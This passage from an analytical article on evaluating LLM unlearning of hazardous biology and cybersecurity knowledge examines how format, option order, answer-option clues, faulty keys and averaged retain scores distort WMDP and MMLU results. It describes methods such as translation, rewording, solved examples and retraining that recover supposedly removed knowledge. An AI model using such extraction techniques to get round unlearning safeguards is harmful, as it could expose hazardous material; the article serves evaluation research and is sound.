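Further training gave a similar split. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology through NPO on multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it through RMU on running text, then trained both on retain material in one format or the other. Letter accuracy on the forget questions tended to return to the base model's level, but text accuracy did not recover in the same way, especially in the NPO models. Recovery also tended to need fewer examples when the retain material had the same format as the unlearning material. A test that retrains the model in the other format could therefore make the unlearning look more durable than it is.

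One explanation is that the models had relearned how to take multiple-choice tests. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, found a similar effect in ordinary models. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. Training on the multiple-choice versions alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and hardly changed the share of questions a model could answer in all four formats. Training on all four versions raised that share from 12.1% to 19.6% for the model GLM4-9B.

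Practice with the format alone can't teach a model which biology answer is correct. If letter accuracy returns to the base model's level, that is evidence that some knowledge survived, unless the wording gives the answers away or the new training supplied them. Text accuracy did not recover, which weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

### One comparison, three verdicts

Feng and colleagues also compared the base version of Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned through RMU and NPO, using the first 100 questions on each WMDP subject. For each question, they searched for the shortest piece of added text that would make the model give the right answer, and counted a success if it was shorter than a fixed limit. They repeated this for three of the four ways of reading an answer. The results are success rates of a search, so they are not comparable with ordinary accuracies, but they do allow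 a comparison with the base model. For biology, the pattern was:

| Unlearned model | Right letter beats the other three | Right letter is the most probable token of all | Written answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | slightly below the base model | well below the base model | below the base model |
| NPO | slightly below the base model | well below the base model | above the base model |

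Judging by the first column alone, neither method appears to have achieved much, while both appear successful in the second. In the third, RMU worked, but NPO made the forgotten answers easier to get than they were before unlearning.

With only 100 questions per subject, the small differences in the first column are uncertain. For the written answers in the third column, Feng and colleagues also report a compression ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest text that makes the model produce it. A higher ratio means the answer is easier to extract. The median ratio for biology was 2.50 in the base model, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. By this measure, NPO made the answers harder to extract, even though the success rate went up. Both can be true if NPO brought more answers within the length limit but lengthened the prompt needed for the typical answer.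 RMU did better than NPO on both measures, but whether NPO appears to have worked depends on which measure a researcher reports.

Feng and colleagues recommend that future evaluations report results across formats in this way, using a "cross-format leakage matrix". In its simplest form, the matrix has a row for each model and a column for each format, and each cell shows how much forget material the model still produces in that format. They accept that sensitivity to format is not necessarily a flaw in other kinds of tests, where users may care about only one format. But unlearning aims to stop the model from producing the material in any format, so substantial leakage in a single column is enough to reject the claim that a model has unlearned something.

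That rule has to be applied carefully, because more formats give a model more chances to guess correctly. In their four-format test, Liu and colleagues count a question as solved in one format if the model gets at least two of three rewordings right. A model that knows nothing and guesses independently each time would solve about 16% of the four-option questions and 50% of the true/false questions, and so about 58% of all questions in at least one format. The columns therefore have to stay separate, each with its own chance level.

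### Moving the correct answer

The order of the options can also change the score. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that had unlearned WMDP material, moving the correct option from position A to position D. They measured unlearning as 100 minus accuracy, so a higher score counts as better unlearning. The scores of three methods improved significantly, although the models had not changed. The score for GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with an extra term for the retain text, rose from 76.0 to 100. Plain gradient ascent also reached 100.

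The GradDiff model's accuracy fell from 24% to zero. Liao and colleagues explain that it produced nearly the same gibberish for every question and strongly favoured the letter A. If it always chose A, its original 24% was the share of questions for which A was correct, and moving every correct answer to A would have raised its accuracy to 100%. A forget accuracy of 24% is almost exactly what researchers hope for, but in the paper's examples the GradDiff model also answers an ordinary history question with a string of repeated symbols.

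A simple fix is to ask every question four times, with the correct option in each position once. A model that always picks A would score exactly 25%, but would never be right in all four positions. A model that guesses independently each time would be right in all four on about 0.4% of the questions, and one that knows the answer should be right every time. Counting the questions that a model gets right in every position would therefore reveal both position bias and lucky guesses. This makes the test four times as long, but the added compute is small with letter scoring because the model doesn't have to write anything.

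Liao and colleagues prefer to have the model write its answer and a second model grade the quality of the text. They say this removes the instability completely, because the score no longer depends on the probabilities of the answer letters. It does remove that cause, but the question still lists the options in some order, which can affect what the model writes. Gringras cites earlier work in which reordering the options changed the accuracy of ordinary models by 13% to 75%. Researchers therefore need to run the same reordering test on the base model before they attribute an order effect to unlearning.

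### Rewording, solved examples and translation

In 2024, Doshi and Stickland tested whether unlearned models would answer the same questions when they were presented differently. They used LLMU and RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tried about 40 variations. Some put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or mathematics, before the real question. Others added irrelevant text, rewrote the question as a poem or a conversation, replaced technical terms with everyday words, or translated the question and its options into one of eleven languages.

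The table gives their results on the WMDP biology questions, in percent. For each model, they reported only the variation with the highest accuracy. "Right when it answers" leaves out questions the model did not answer.

| Model and method | Base model | Unlearned, standard question | Right when it answers | Unlearned, best variation | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 25.4 (translation) | 33.3 |
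| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 29.3 (translation) | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 37.4 (translation) | 48.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 21.3 (solved examples) | 30.4 |

The largest increase here is for Llama-3-8B after LLMU, from 3.0% to 37.4%. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. The model answered only about 5% of the standard questions but about 77% of the translated ones, where its answers were right somewhat less often. Translation mostly made the model more likely to answer. Since nearly half of its answers to the translated questions were right, a good deal of its knowledge had survived.

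The same calculation shows a smaller effect for RMU on Llama-3-8B. Solved examples raised the share of questions the model answered from about 36% to about 70%, but about 30% of its answers were correct with or without the examples. That is only a little better than guessing, so this test detected much less surviving knowledge after RMU than after LLMU.

The paper reports a 1,750% increase in accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, again for Llama-3-8B after LLMU. The percentage is so large because accuracy started near zero, rising from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance for four options. The result is still evidence that knowledge survived, because the model was right on 46.8% of the questions it answered after translation, close to the base model's accuracy of 46.6%. The comparison is imperfect, since the unlearned model may have answered mainly the easier questions.

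Doshi and Stickland tested the Zephyr-7B version of RMU using the model that the WMDP team had released. Its biology accuracy was 31.2% with letter scoring but 14.6% on their standard questions, where a missing answer counted as wrong. Their best variation doubled the lower figure to 29.3%, which is still slightly below the letter score, so the increase recovered no accuracy beyond what letter scoring had already measured.

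Choosing the best of about 40 variations inflates the results, on average by up to about 2.6 points on the biology questions. This can't explain a rise to 37.4%, but it matters for scores in the high twenties. No variation restored the base model's accuracy in any of the twelve tested combinations of model, method and subject. The highest score was 39.6%, for Llama-3-8B after unlearning biology as a whole with LLMU, compared with 69.6% before unlearning.

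After LLMU, Zephyr-7B was right on 68.9% of the English questions it answered, but on only 33.3% when the questions were translated into Bengali. Either the knowledge was less accessible in Bengali or the model had never been good at Bengali. Doshi and Stickland reported base-model scores only for the standard English questions, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Liao and colleagues returned to translation in 2026 with other methods, including NPO. Their NPO model answered English questions from the forget test with meaningless repetition, but produced fluent text when they asked the same questions in Spanish. They conclude that the model had forgotten particular training examples but kept the underlying knowledge. The damage to the model's writing clearly depended on the language, but their published example isn't evidence that the knowledge remained. When asked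 in Spanish about a type of bacterial secretion system, the model produced an irrelevant story about a woman having surgery for tumours.

### Testing the base model in every format

To separate the effect of unlearning from that of format, researchers need to test the base and unlearned models on the same questions in every format. If both models do worse in one format, that format is harder. If the unlearned model's accuracy falls much further below the base model's in one format than in another, unlearning has either changed how the model responds to that format or removed only some of the forms in which the model can express the knowledge.

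The drop in accuracy isn't a fair comparison by itself, because the base model starts at a different height in each format. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that unlearning removed:

$$\text{share lost}_f=\frac{B_f-U_f}{B_f-c_f}$$

where $B_f$ and $U_f$ are the accuracies of the base and unlearned models in format $f$, and $c_f$ is the chance level in that format. The following numbers are invented, but the difference between the first two base scores is about as large as the one that Lee and colleagues found.

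| Format | Chance level | Base model | Unlearned model | Drop in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 25% | 64% | 30% | 34 | 87% |
| Text scoring | 25% | 40% | 30% | 10 | 67% |
| Free generation | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40 | 80% |

The last column shows that unlearning removed most of the measurable knowledge in every format, though it removed the least under text scoring. The unlearned model's accuracy alone would suggest that the format made no difference, because it is the same under letter scoring and text scoring. The drops alone would suggest that unlearning barely worked under text scoring.

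The low base score also makes the text result less certain. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of the share lost is about 3 percentage points for letter scoring and about 9 for text scoring, so a 20-point difference between the two formats would be suggestive but not conclusive. If the base model barely beats chance in some format, the test provides little evidence about forgetting in that format, whatever the unlearned model scores.

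The retain questions need the same treatment. An unlearned model may do badly at writing answers about hazardous biology because it has become worse at writing answers in general. Feng and colleagues' chemistry results provide such a check, because none of their models had unlearned chemistry. On those questions, the RMU model's success rates in the two letter formats were similar to the base model's, while the NPO models' were lower. Some of the NPO models' apparent loss of biology knowledge in those formats may therefore have been a general loss of the ability to answer with a letter.

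## Can the questions be answered without the knowledge?

The answer options often contain clues, so a model without the knowledge can score above the 25% chance level, which assumes random guessing. The following invented question about ships is an example.

What does a ship's keel do?

- A. It stores fuel.
- B. It turns the ship.
- C. It runs along the bottom of the hull, where it stiffens the structure and reduces sideways drift.
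- D. It entertains the crew.

Someone who has never heard of a keel can rule out D, since no part of a hull does that, and has good reason to guess C. Right answers tend to be longer and more detailed because the writer has to make them true, while a wrong answer can be short and vague. Wording can also give the answer away. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) quotes a WMDP cybersecurity question about a setting called "max_len" in a program for testing software. All four options mention a maximum of something, but only the right one mentions length.

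### How much the options give away

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. This rule requires no knowledge of biology and can be applied without reading the question. In 2024, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B both scored only about 31% after unlearning with RMU. Even if no knowledge survived, they could have stayed slightly above chance by making weak use of clues such as option length.

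O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. The researchers included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was released, so it should not have memorised the test. If the models' successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 179 of the 1,273 questions. They were all right on 405, so largely the same questions were easy for all of them.

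But a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question by using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and use what it knows to answer correctly. They therefore also ask models to guess the missing question, and count a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. For MMLU, they put the share at about 12%.

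Something similar happens in the biology half of WMDP, where many options are complete statements. A model that knows virology can often tell which of four statements about a viral enzyme is true without seeing the question. The 50% to 55% accuracy from options alone therefore reflects both clues and knowledge, whereas the 46% from the longest-option rule comes only from the clue of option length.

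The options in the retain test also contain clues, though apparently weaker ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone. It reached 39% on held-out MMLU questions. They treat such figures as a lower limit on how much the options reveal, since a better classifier might find more.

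None of this proves that models rely on clues in the options when they can see the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this with 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose models that depend too much on the options. They found no such dependence in any of 12 models. But a model that knows the answer doesn't need to guess, and unlearning removes that knowledge. The result is therefore more reassuring about ordinary model rankings than about forget accuracy.

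### Removing the questions that models could guess

O'Brien and colleagues built two repaired versions of the biology test. For one, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, and scored the remaining 868 as ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The other version uses length-corrected text scoring, so the model never sees the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those that include "all of the above" as an answer or ask which of the following is most effective. Removing these left 1,076 questions.

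They needed these tests to evaluate models that had never learned the hazardous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered documents about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it kept those that a classifier rated harmless. The table shows accuracy in percent.

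| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Removing the guessable questions lowers the unfiltered model's accuracy by almost ten points and brings the filtered models to within ten points of chance. Filtering the training text also lowered accuracy more on the guessable questions than on the others, by 24 points versus 9 with the strong filter. If the guessable questions had measured only skill at guessing, withholding biology text should have made little difference. Removing them therefore discards some measurement of knowledge as well as the clues.

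The filtered models are the closest available reference for a model ignorant of hazardous biology. They score about 40% on the full test, where guessing would score 25%. Some of the difference may come from hazardous knowledge that slipped past the filter, and some will come from ordinary biology, which helps a model rule out implausible options and which everybody wants it to keep. But the same models scored at about chance on the 1,076 text-scored questions, so most of their advantage over guessing probably came from seeing the options. This evidence is weaker than it looks because text scoring can miss knowledge that a model has.

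O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered model did worse because it had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 practice documents from MMLU, screened for hazardous biology. Both gained only about two points on the 868 questions, so lack of practice can't explain the gap.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous biology papers with false content and trained on the result, expecting this to lower the scores further. It often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Models can't learn right answers from false biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the training made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to use the clues in the options, but they did not test this.

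### One score, two mistakes

Suppose a model that knows nothing relevant can still score 40% on a test by using clues in the answer options. The four models below differ in how many answers they know and in whether they can still use clues to answer the rest.

| Model | Answers it knows | Uses clues on the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 50% | yes | 70% |
| Ignorant, otherwise intact | 0% | yes | 40% |
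| Partly unlearned, can't use clues | 20% | no | 40% |
| Ignorant, can't use clues | 0% | no | 25% |

Unlearning should produce the model that lacks the targeted knowledge but is otherwise intact. That model's 40% accuracy looks like a partial failure when compared with a chance level of 25%. The usual correction for guessing gives $(0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 20\%$, which would mean the model retains a fifth of the answers. The partly unlearned model, which does retain a fifth of them, gets the same score.

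Treating 25% as a perfect result is the opposite mistake, because a model can only score that low on this test by losing its ability to use clues as well as its knowledge. The ability to notice which of four statements is most specific, or which one is absurd, isn't hazardous, so a method that destroys it does damage it was supposed to avoid.

A fairer correction replaces the chance level with the accuracy $g$ that clues alone would give:

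$$k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-g}{1-g}$$

If $g$ were 40% for Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions, the base model would know about 40% of the answers rather than the 52% that the usual correction gives. After RMU, $k$ would be about −15%, which is impossible, so either $g$ is below 40% for Zephyr-7B or RMU stopped the model from using the clues. We can't tell which from the published scores, because $g$ depends on the model, and a small model may miss clues that a large one uses.

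The same thing may have happened when O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower accuracy than filtering on the 868 multiple-choice questions but slightly higher accuracy on the text-scored ones. We would expect this if circuit breaking, unlike filtering, disrupted the model's handling of the options, though differences this small could have other causes. In any case, ranking by lowest multiple-choice accuracy would favour the scrambled model over the one that never learned the material.

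### Length clues in the cybersecurity questions

The evidence for cybersecurity is much thinner. Sondej and Yang unlearned WMDP material from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on other facts from the same field to see whether the lost answers came back. Some did. To find out why, they gave Claude Opus 4.1 the questions and a measure of how far each had recovered, and asked whether anything in the text predicted the recovery. According to its response, the correct options in the recovering questions were often the most detailed and specific.

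Sondej and Yang then found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions whose accuracy rose after the retraining, compared with 14% of the other questions.

The rest were only seven questions, so 14% means one question. If length had nothing to do with recovery, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9% of the time. The researchers also looked for a pattern and measured it on the same questions, which makes a chance finding more likely. They had already discarded every question whose correct answer was 60 characters or longer, so the sample doesn't represent all 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

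Sondej and Yang present this as a suspicion, and it is a reasonable one. If they are right, some of the accuracy that returns after retraining comes from recovered skill at guessing. Comparing how much accuracy recovers on questions whose correct answer is the longest option with how much recovers on the rest, across the full set, would test this.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key lower the score of a model that knows a lot, just as clues raise the score of one that knows nothing. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, a second correct option or a reference to missing material.

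The errors are spread very unevenly. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, including about 30% where the key marked the wrong answer as correct. For one question, the keyed answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Virology matters more here than its size suggests, because Li and colleagues used it as an adjacent subject that a model should keep, and Doshi and Stickland included it in their forget test for biology.

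Suppose a model picks the truly correct option when it knows the answer and guesses evenly otherwise. On a wrongly keyed question, the model that knows is always marked down, while the one that guesses matches the key a quarter of the time. With a share $w$ of wrong keys and a share $k$ of known answers,

$$\text{accuracy}=0.25+k\,(0.75-w).$$

A model that knows everything scores 100% if no keys are wrong, but 70% if $w = 0.30$. That roughly fits what Gema and colleagues found for ten leading models of the time, which scored 55% to 60% on the whole virology sample and 86% to 93% on the sound questions. Rankings also changed, with Llama 3.1 405B going from 16th on all the virology questions to tied for first on the sound ones.

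The lower ceiling also makes every loss of knowledge look smaller. If unlearning removes a tenth of the knowledge in a subject, accuracy should fall by 7.5 points, but it falls by only 4.5 if 30% of the answer keys are wrong. Li and colleagues saw virology accuracy drop steeply after RMU, but the loss of knowledge was probably greater than that drop suggests. The effect is slight for MMLU as a whole. Even if all the faulty questions, 6.49% of the total, had wrong keys, the ceiling would be about 93.5% and the same loss would lower accuracy by 6.9 points.

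Faulty questions also add noise. When a question is unclear, no option is clearly best, so a small change to a model's weights can change its answer. If the model matched the answer key on all the faulty questions only by chance, both before and after unlearning, this alone would typically move the overall MMLU score by about 0.1 points. On a 100-question virology test with 57 faulty questions, it would typically move the score by 4 to 5 points.

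Nobody seems to have published an error rate for WMDP. Expert checks of its biology and chemistry questions should have limited the errors, but some doubtful answer keys remain. For example, O'Brien and colleagues reprint a question about why historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. Options A and C both give plausible reasons and D is "Both A and C", yet the answer marked correct is A. For comparison, *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of 15 Arabic test sets that removed 5.3% of the questions, about half of them because the answer key was wrong. Similar faults in WMDP would lower the base model's score but leave a guessing model at 25%, so the measured drop would understate how much knowledge a method removed.

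Correcting errors in benchmarks requires people. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tried to find bad questions automatically from the probabilities that models assign to the options. The method caught between 22% and 44% of the MMLU questions that experts had marked as flawed, but the comparison included only nine such questions, so the true rate could be quite different. Errors also spread, because new tests often reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from source benchmarks repeated unchanged in later ones.

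A model can also answer without the knowledge by remembering the test, and wrong answer keys can help reveal this. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions in training. Balepur and colleagues found about 45% of a sample of MMLU questions online, and ten models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the others. The questions found online may be easier, so memory may not explain the whole gap. If a model has memorised a forget question, a drop in accuracy could mean that it no longer remembers the question but still knows the subject.

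### How far the repaired sets help

Multiple choice still has advantages. With letter scoring, each question takes only one pass through the model, and nobody has to judge the answer. Almost every earlier result uses the format, and newer papers such as *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) still report plain accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, so scores can be compared at least roughly across years. The format also works on models that were not trained as chat assistants, which mattered to O'Brien and colleagues because their models could not hold a conversation.

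Showing the options can even reveal knowledge that a test of written answers would miss. Sondej and Yang tried an unlearning objective that directly lowers the model's score for each word of the hazardous answer. The model largely stopped producing the answers but could still recognise them in a list. Liu and colleagues, in their work on training with several question formats, point out that dropping the options moves the difficulty to grading. Chandak and colleagues prefer written answers but suggest reporting multiple-choice scores too, because a model might learn to fool a grader.

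The 868-question set is a clear improvement on the full biology test, but it still contains clues because O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models guessed it correctly. Judging from their published accuracies, Llama 3.3 would still get about 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, Llama 4 Scout 29% and OLMo 2 27%. The figure for Llama 3.3 is almost six standard errors above chance. Forgetting can also lower accuracy less on the smaller set, because the unfiltered model starts only 18 points above chance, compared with 28 on the full test.

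A repair that makes it harder for prompted models to answer without the question may not work against a model trained to do so. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of the commonsense test HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the answer options score lower on it than on the original. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Rewriting the options can also introduce errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. Balepur and colleagues judged that the share of questions with a "wrong" option that was actually right had risen from 10% to 22%. In one question about the change in an atomic number, the correct answer was "zero", and a supposedly wrong option said that the number does not change.

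The 1,076-question set removes the comparison between options, which deals with length and elimination more thoroughly. Its weakness is text scoring. Chandak and colleagues compared several scoring methods with a check of the model's written answers on a set of hard mathematics problems, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26 and text scoring only 0.07. Agreement may well be better on factual biology, because text scoring gives a model no room for the working that mathematics requires.

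Neither set covers cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang made their own selection, keeping only questions with short answers and dropping "all of the above" and "none of the above", which left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions. They wanted answers made up mostly of the hazardous fact. *RepSelect* (2026) uses sets of the same size and measures the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Its final test uses half the questions, which leaves 95 for biology. An accuracy based on 95 questions would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points at chance level, too large to separate most competing methods.

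Researchers could learn more from the full sets by looking at the mistakes. The longest option is wrong on over half of the WMDP biology questions, and a model that relies on length will choose it on those questions more often than it would from knowledge alone. Counting those choices before and after unlearning would show whether the method had changed the model's use of this clue, and requires only the answers from the standard test.

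## Does a high retain score show that other knowledge survived?

Retain accuracy is usually a single score for all of MMLU. An average over about 14,000 questions can barely change even if the model loses all its knowledge of one subject. Accuracy is most likely to fall in the subjects closest to the forgotten material, which make up only a small part of the test.

### How the average hides a loss

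MMLU has 166 virology questions. If a model's virology accuracy falls by 25 points and nothing else changes, its overall accuracy falls by 25 × 166/14,000, or about 0.3 points. In general,

$$\Delta_{\text{MMLU}}=\sum_s\frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the change in accuracy on subject $s$, $n_s$ is the number of questions on that subject and $N$ is the total. A change of 0.3 points is hard to tell from luck, because the standard error of a difference between two MMLU scores can easily be 0.2 points. Giving all 57 subjects equal weight would help only a little, since a 25-point fall in one of them would still move the average by just 0.4 points.

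The experiment that made RMU a standard method has this pattern. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reprints the WMDP paper's scores for Zephyr-7B by subject. In the table below, "share lost" is the share of above-chance accuracy the model lost, and the last column is the effect on the overall MMLU score.

| Subject | Questions | Before RMU | After RMU | Share lost | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
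| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% | −0.31 points |
| Computer security | 100 | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% | −0.14 points |
| College biology | 144 | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% | −0.05 points |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 4% | −0.01 points |
| All of MMLU | about 14,000 | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% | −1.0 points |

Zephyr-7B lost nearly all the virology knowledge that the test could detect and half of the computer security knowledge, while its overall score fell by one point. The four subjects account for less than 4% of the questions but about half of that fall.

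The WMDP team reported this problem with CUT, the method in the benchmark's first release. Li and colleagues wrote that CUT "unlearns too much" because it removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. They attributed this to the use of general Wikipedia material as the retain text. On the larger Yi-34B, CUT lowered computer security from 84% to 46% and college computer science from 67% to 52%, while MMLU fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. The same four subjects account for only about a fifth of that 3.9-point fall, so the damage must have spread well beyond them.

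The average can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Thaker and colleagues tested a simple filter that classifies incoming questions as forget or retain. Its forget accuracy on WMDP biology was 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%. It kept virology at 49.4% and computer security at 66.0%, close to the base model's scores, but its overall MMLU accuracy was 54.1%, three points below RMU's. Anyone comparing only WMDP biology and MMLU would prefer RMU, although RMU had wiped out its knowledge of virology. The filter also has faults that the retain score doesn't show, since it hardly lowered cybersecurity accuracy and leaves all the knowledge in the model.

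### Giving the neighbours their own score

The obvious remedy is to score adjacent subjects separately. Li and colleagues did this when they used CUT to make Zephyr-7B forget economics, law or physics. After the model unlearned international and professional law, its accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning economics lowered its accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Unlearning physics lowered its accuracy on mathematics only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but the starting score was less than ten points above chance, so it had little room to fall.

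In these settings, the overall MMLU score is also misleading because it includes the questions the model is supposed to get wrong, which makes the loss of other knowledge look larger than it is. When the model unlearned law, the overall score fell from 58.6% to 50.8%. The forget test has more than 1,000 questions according to Li and colleagues, and accuracy on it fell by almost 34 points, so at least 2.4 points of the overall fall came from the intended forgetting. A retain score should exclude those questions.

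O'Brien and colleagues addressed this in *Deep Ignorance* by reporting two MMLU scores, one for 53 subjects without biology and one for high school and college biology. A model that forgot biology too broadly would do badly on the second even if it did well on the first. This check still depends on choosing subjects close enough to the forgotten material. Zephyr-7B lost only five points on college biology after RMU, so a score based on general biology would have missed most of the damage to virology.

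Choosing the neighbouring subjects in advance is better than looking for the largest fall among all 57 subjects, because a large fall can occur by chance. If unlearning changes whether the model is right on 10% of the questions in a 100-question subject, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 3.2 points. The largest fall among 57 such subjects would then average about seven points by chance alone.

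### TRIAGE

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) splits questions into forget, adjacent and general groups, and compares each model's answers with changes inside the model. The study applied 12 unlearning methods to four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B). In the WMDP experiments, the forget questions are WMDP biology and cybersecurity, the adjacent questions come from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security, and the general questions are the rest of MMLU.

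For each group, they calculate the relative drop in accuracy, and they call the difference between the forget and adjacent drops the behavioural gap:

$$\delta=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}},\qquad \text{gap}=\delta_{\text{forget}}-\delta_{\text{adjacent}}$$

A positive gap means that the model lost proportionally more accuracy on the forget questions than on the adjacent ones. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B starts at 57% on the forget questions and 76% on the adjacent ones. If it fell to 25% on both, the level expected from guessing, its gap would be −11, even though it had lost all measurable knowledge of both.

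The internal measure is based on how sensitive the model is to each of its weights. For a given text, one can calculate how strongly the model's prediction error would respond to a tiny change in one weight. Squaring that response and averaging it over many texts gives the weight's sensitivity, and a list of these values shows which weights matter most for that kind of text. Ataee and Triantafillou compute the list before and after unlearning and measure how far it has moved:

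$$\Delta\text{CoFi}=100\%\times\frac{\lVert \hat F_{\text{before}}-\hat F_{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert \hat F_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

where $\hat F$ is the list of sensitivities and the bars mean its length as a vector. If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3.5 after it, the list would have a length of 5 and would have moved by 0.5, a shift of 10%. They calculate the shift on forget text, adjacent text and general text (WikiText), and then place each unlearned model in one of four classes.

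- **No-op:** the shift is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters as large as the bigger of the other two.
- **Partially localised:** the model fits neither description above, and the shift is larger on forget text than on adjacent text.
- **Collateral dominant:** the model fits neither of the first two descriptions, and the shift on adjacent text is at least as large as on forget text.

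The three-quarters threshold comes from the data. Among 65 combinations of method and model with a measurable shift, none had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range would have given the same classes.

The table shows four of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer one reply to another, and Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU. The internal gap is the shift on forget text minus the shift on adjacent text.

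| Method | Accuracy drop: forget | Accuracy drop: adjacent | Behavioural gap | Internal shift: forget | Internal shift: adjacent | Internal shift: general | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | +20.5 | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | +1.01 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | +4.7 | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | −0.19 |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% | +2.7 | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | −10.22 |
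| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | −2.3 | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | −2.69 |

RMU is the only one of the 12 methods that counts as partially localised on this model. It forgot selectively, but the model still lost over a quarter of its accuracy on the adjacent questions. The usual retain score would have shown almost none of this loss, because accuracy on the rest of MMLU only fell from 65.7% to 64.7%. Adaptive-RMU forgot slightly more and damaged accuracy on the adjacent questions nearly as much as on its target, while accuracy on the rest of MMLU was still 61.4%. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the rest of MMLU to 26.8%, which any retain test would detect.

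DPO barely lowered accuracy on the forget questions or the adjacent ones, yet the model's internals shifted more than twice as much on adjacent text as on forget text. Ataee and Triantafillou also report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. After DPO, perplexity on adjacent text rose by a factor of about $10^{28}$, while perplexity on WikiText did not change. They treat perplexity only as a rough check, but an increase this large is far outside the range in which a model writes usable text. It seems the model could still pick the right letter for most questions on adjacent subjects but could no longer predict ordinary prose about them. A multiple-choice retain test would miss that loss even if it covered those subjects.

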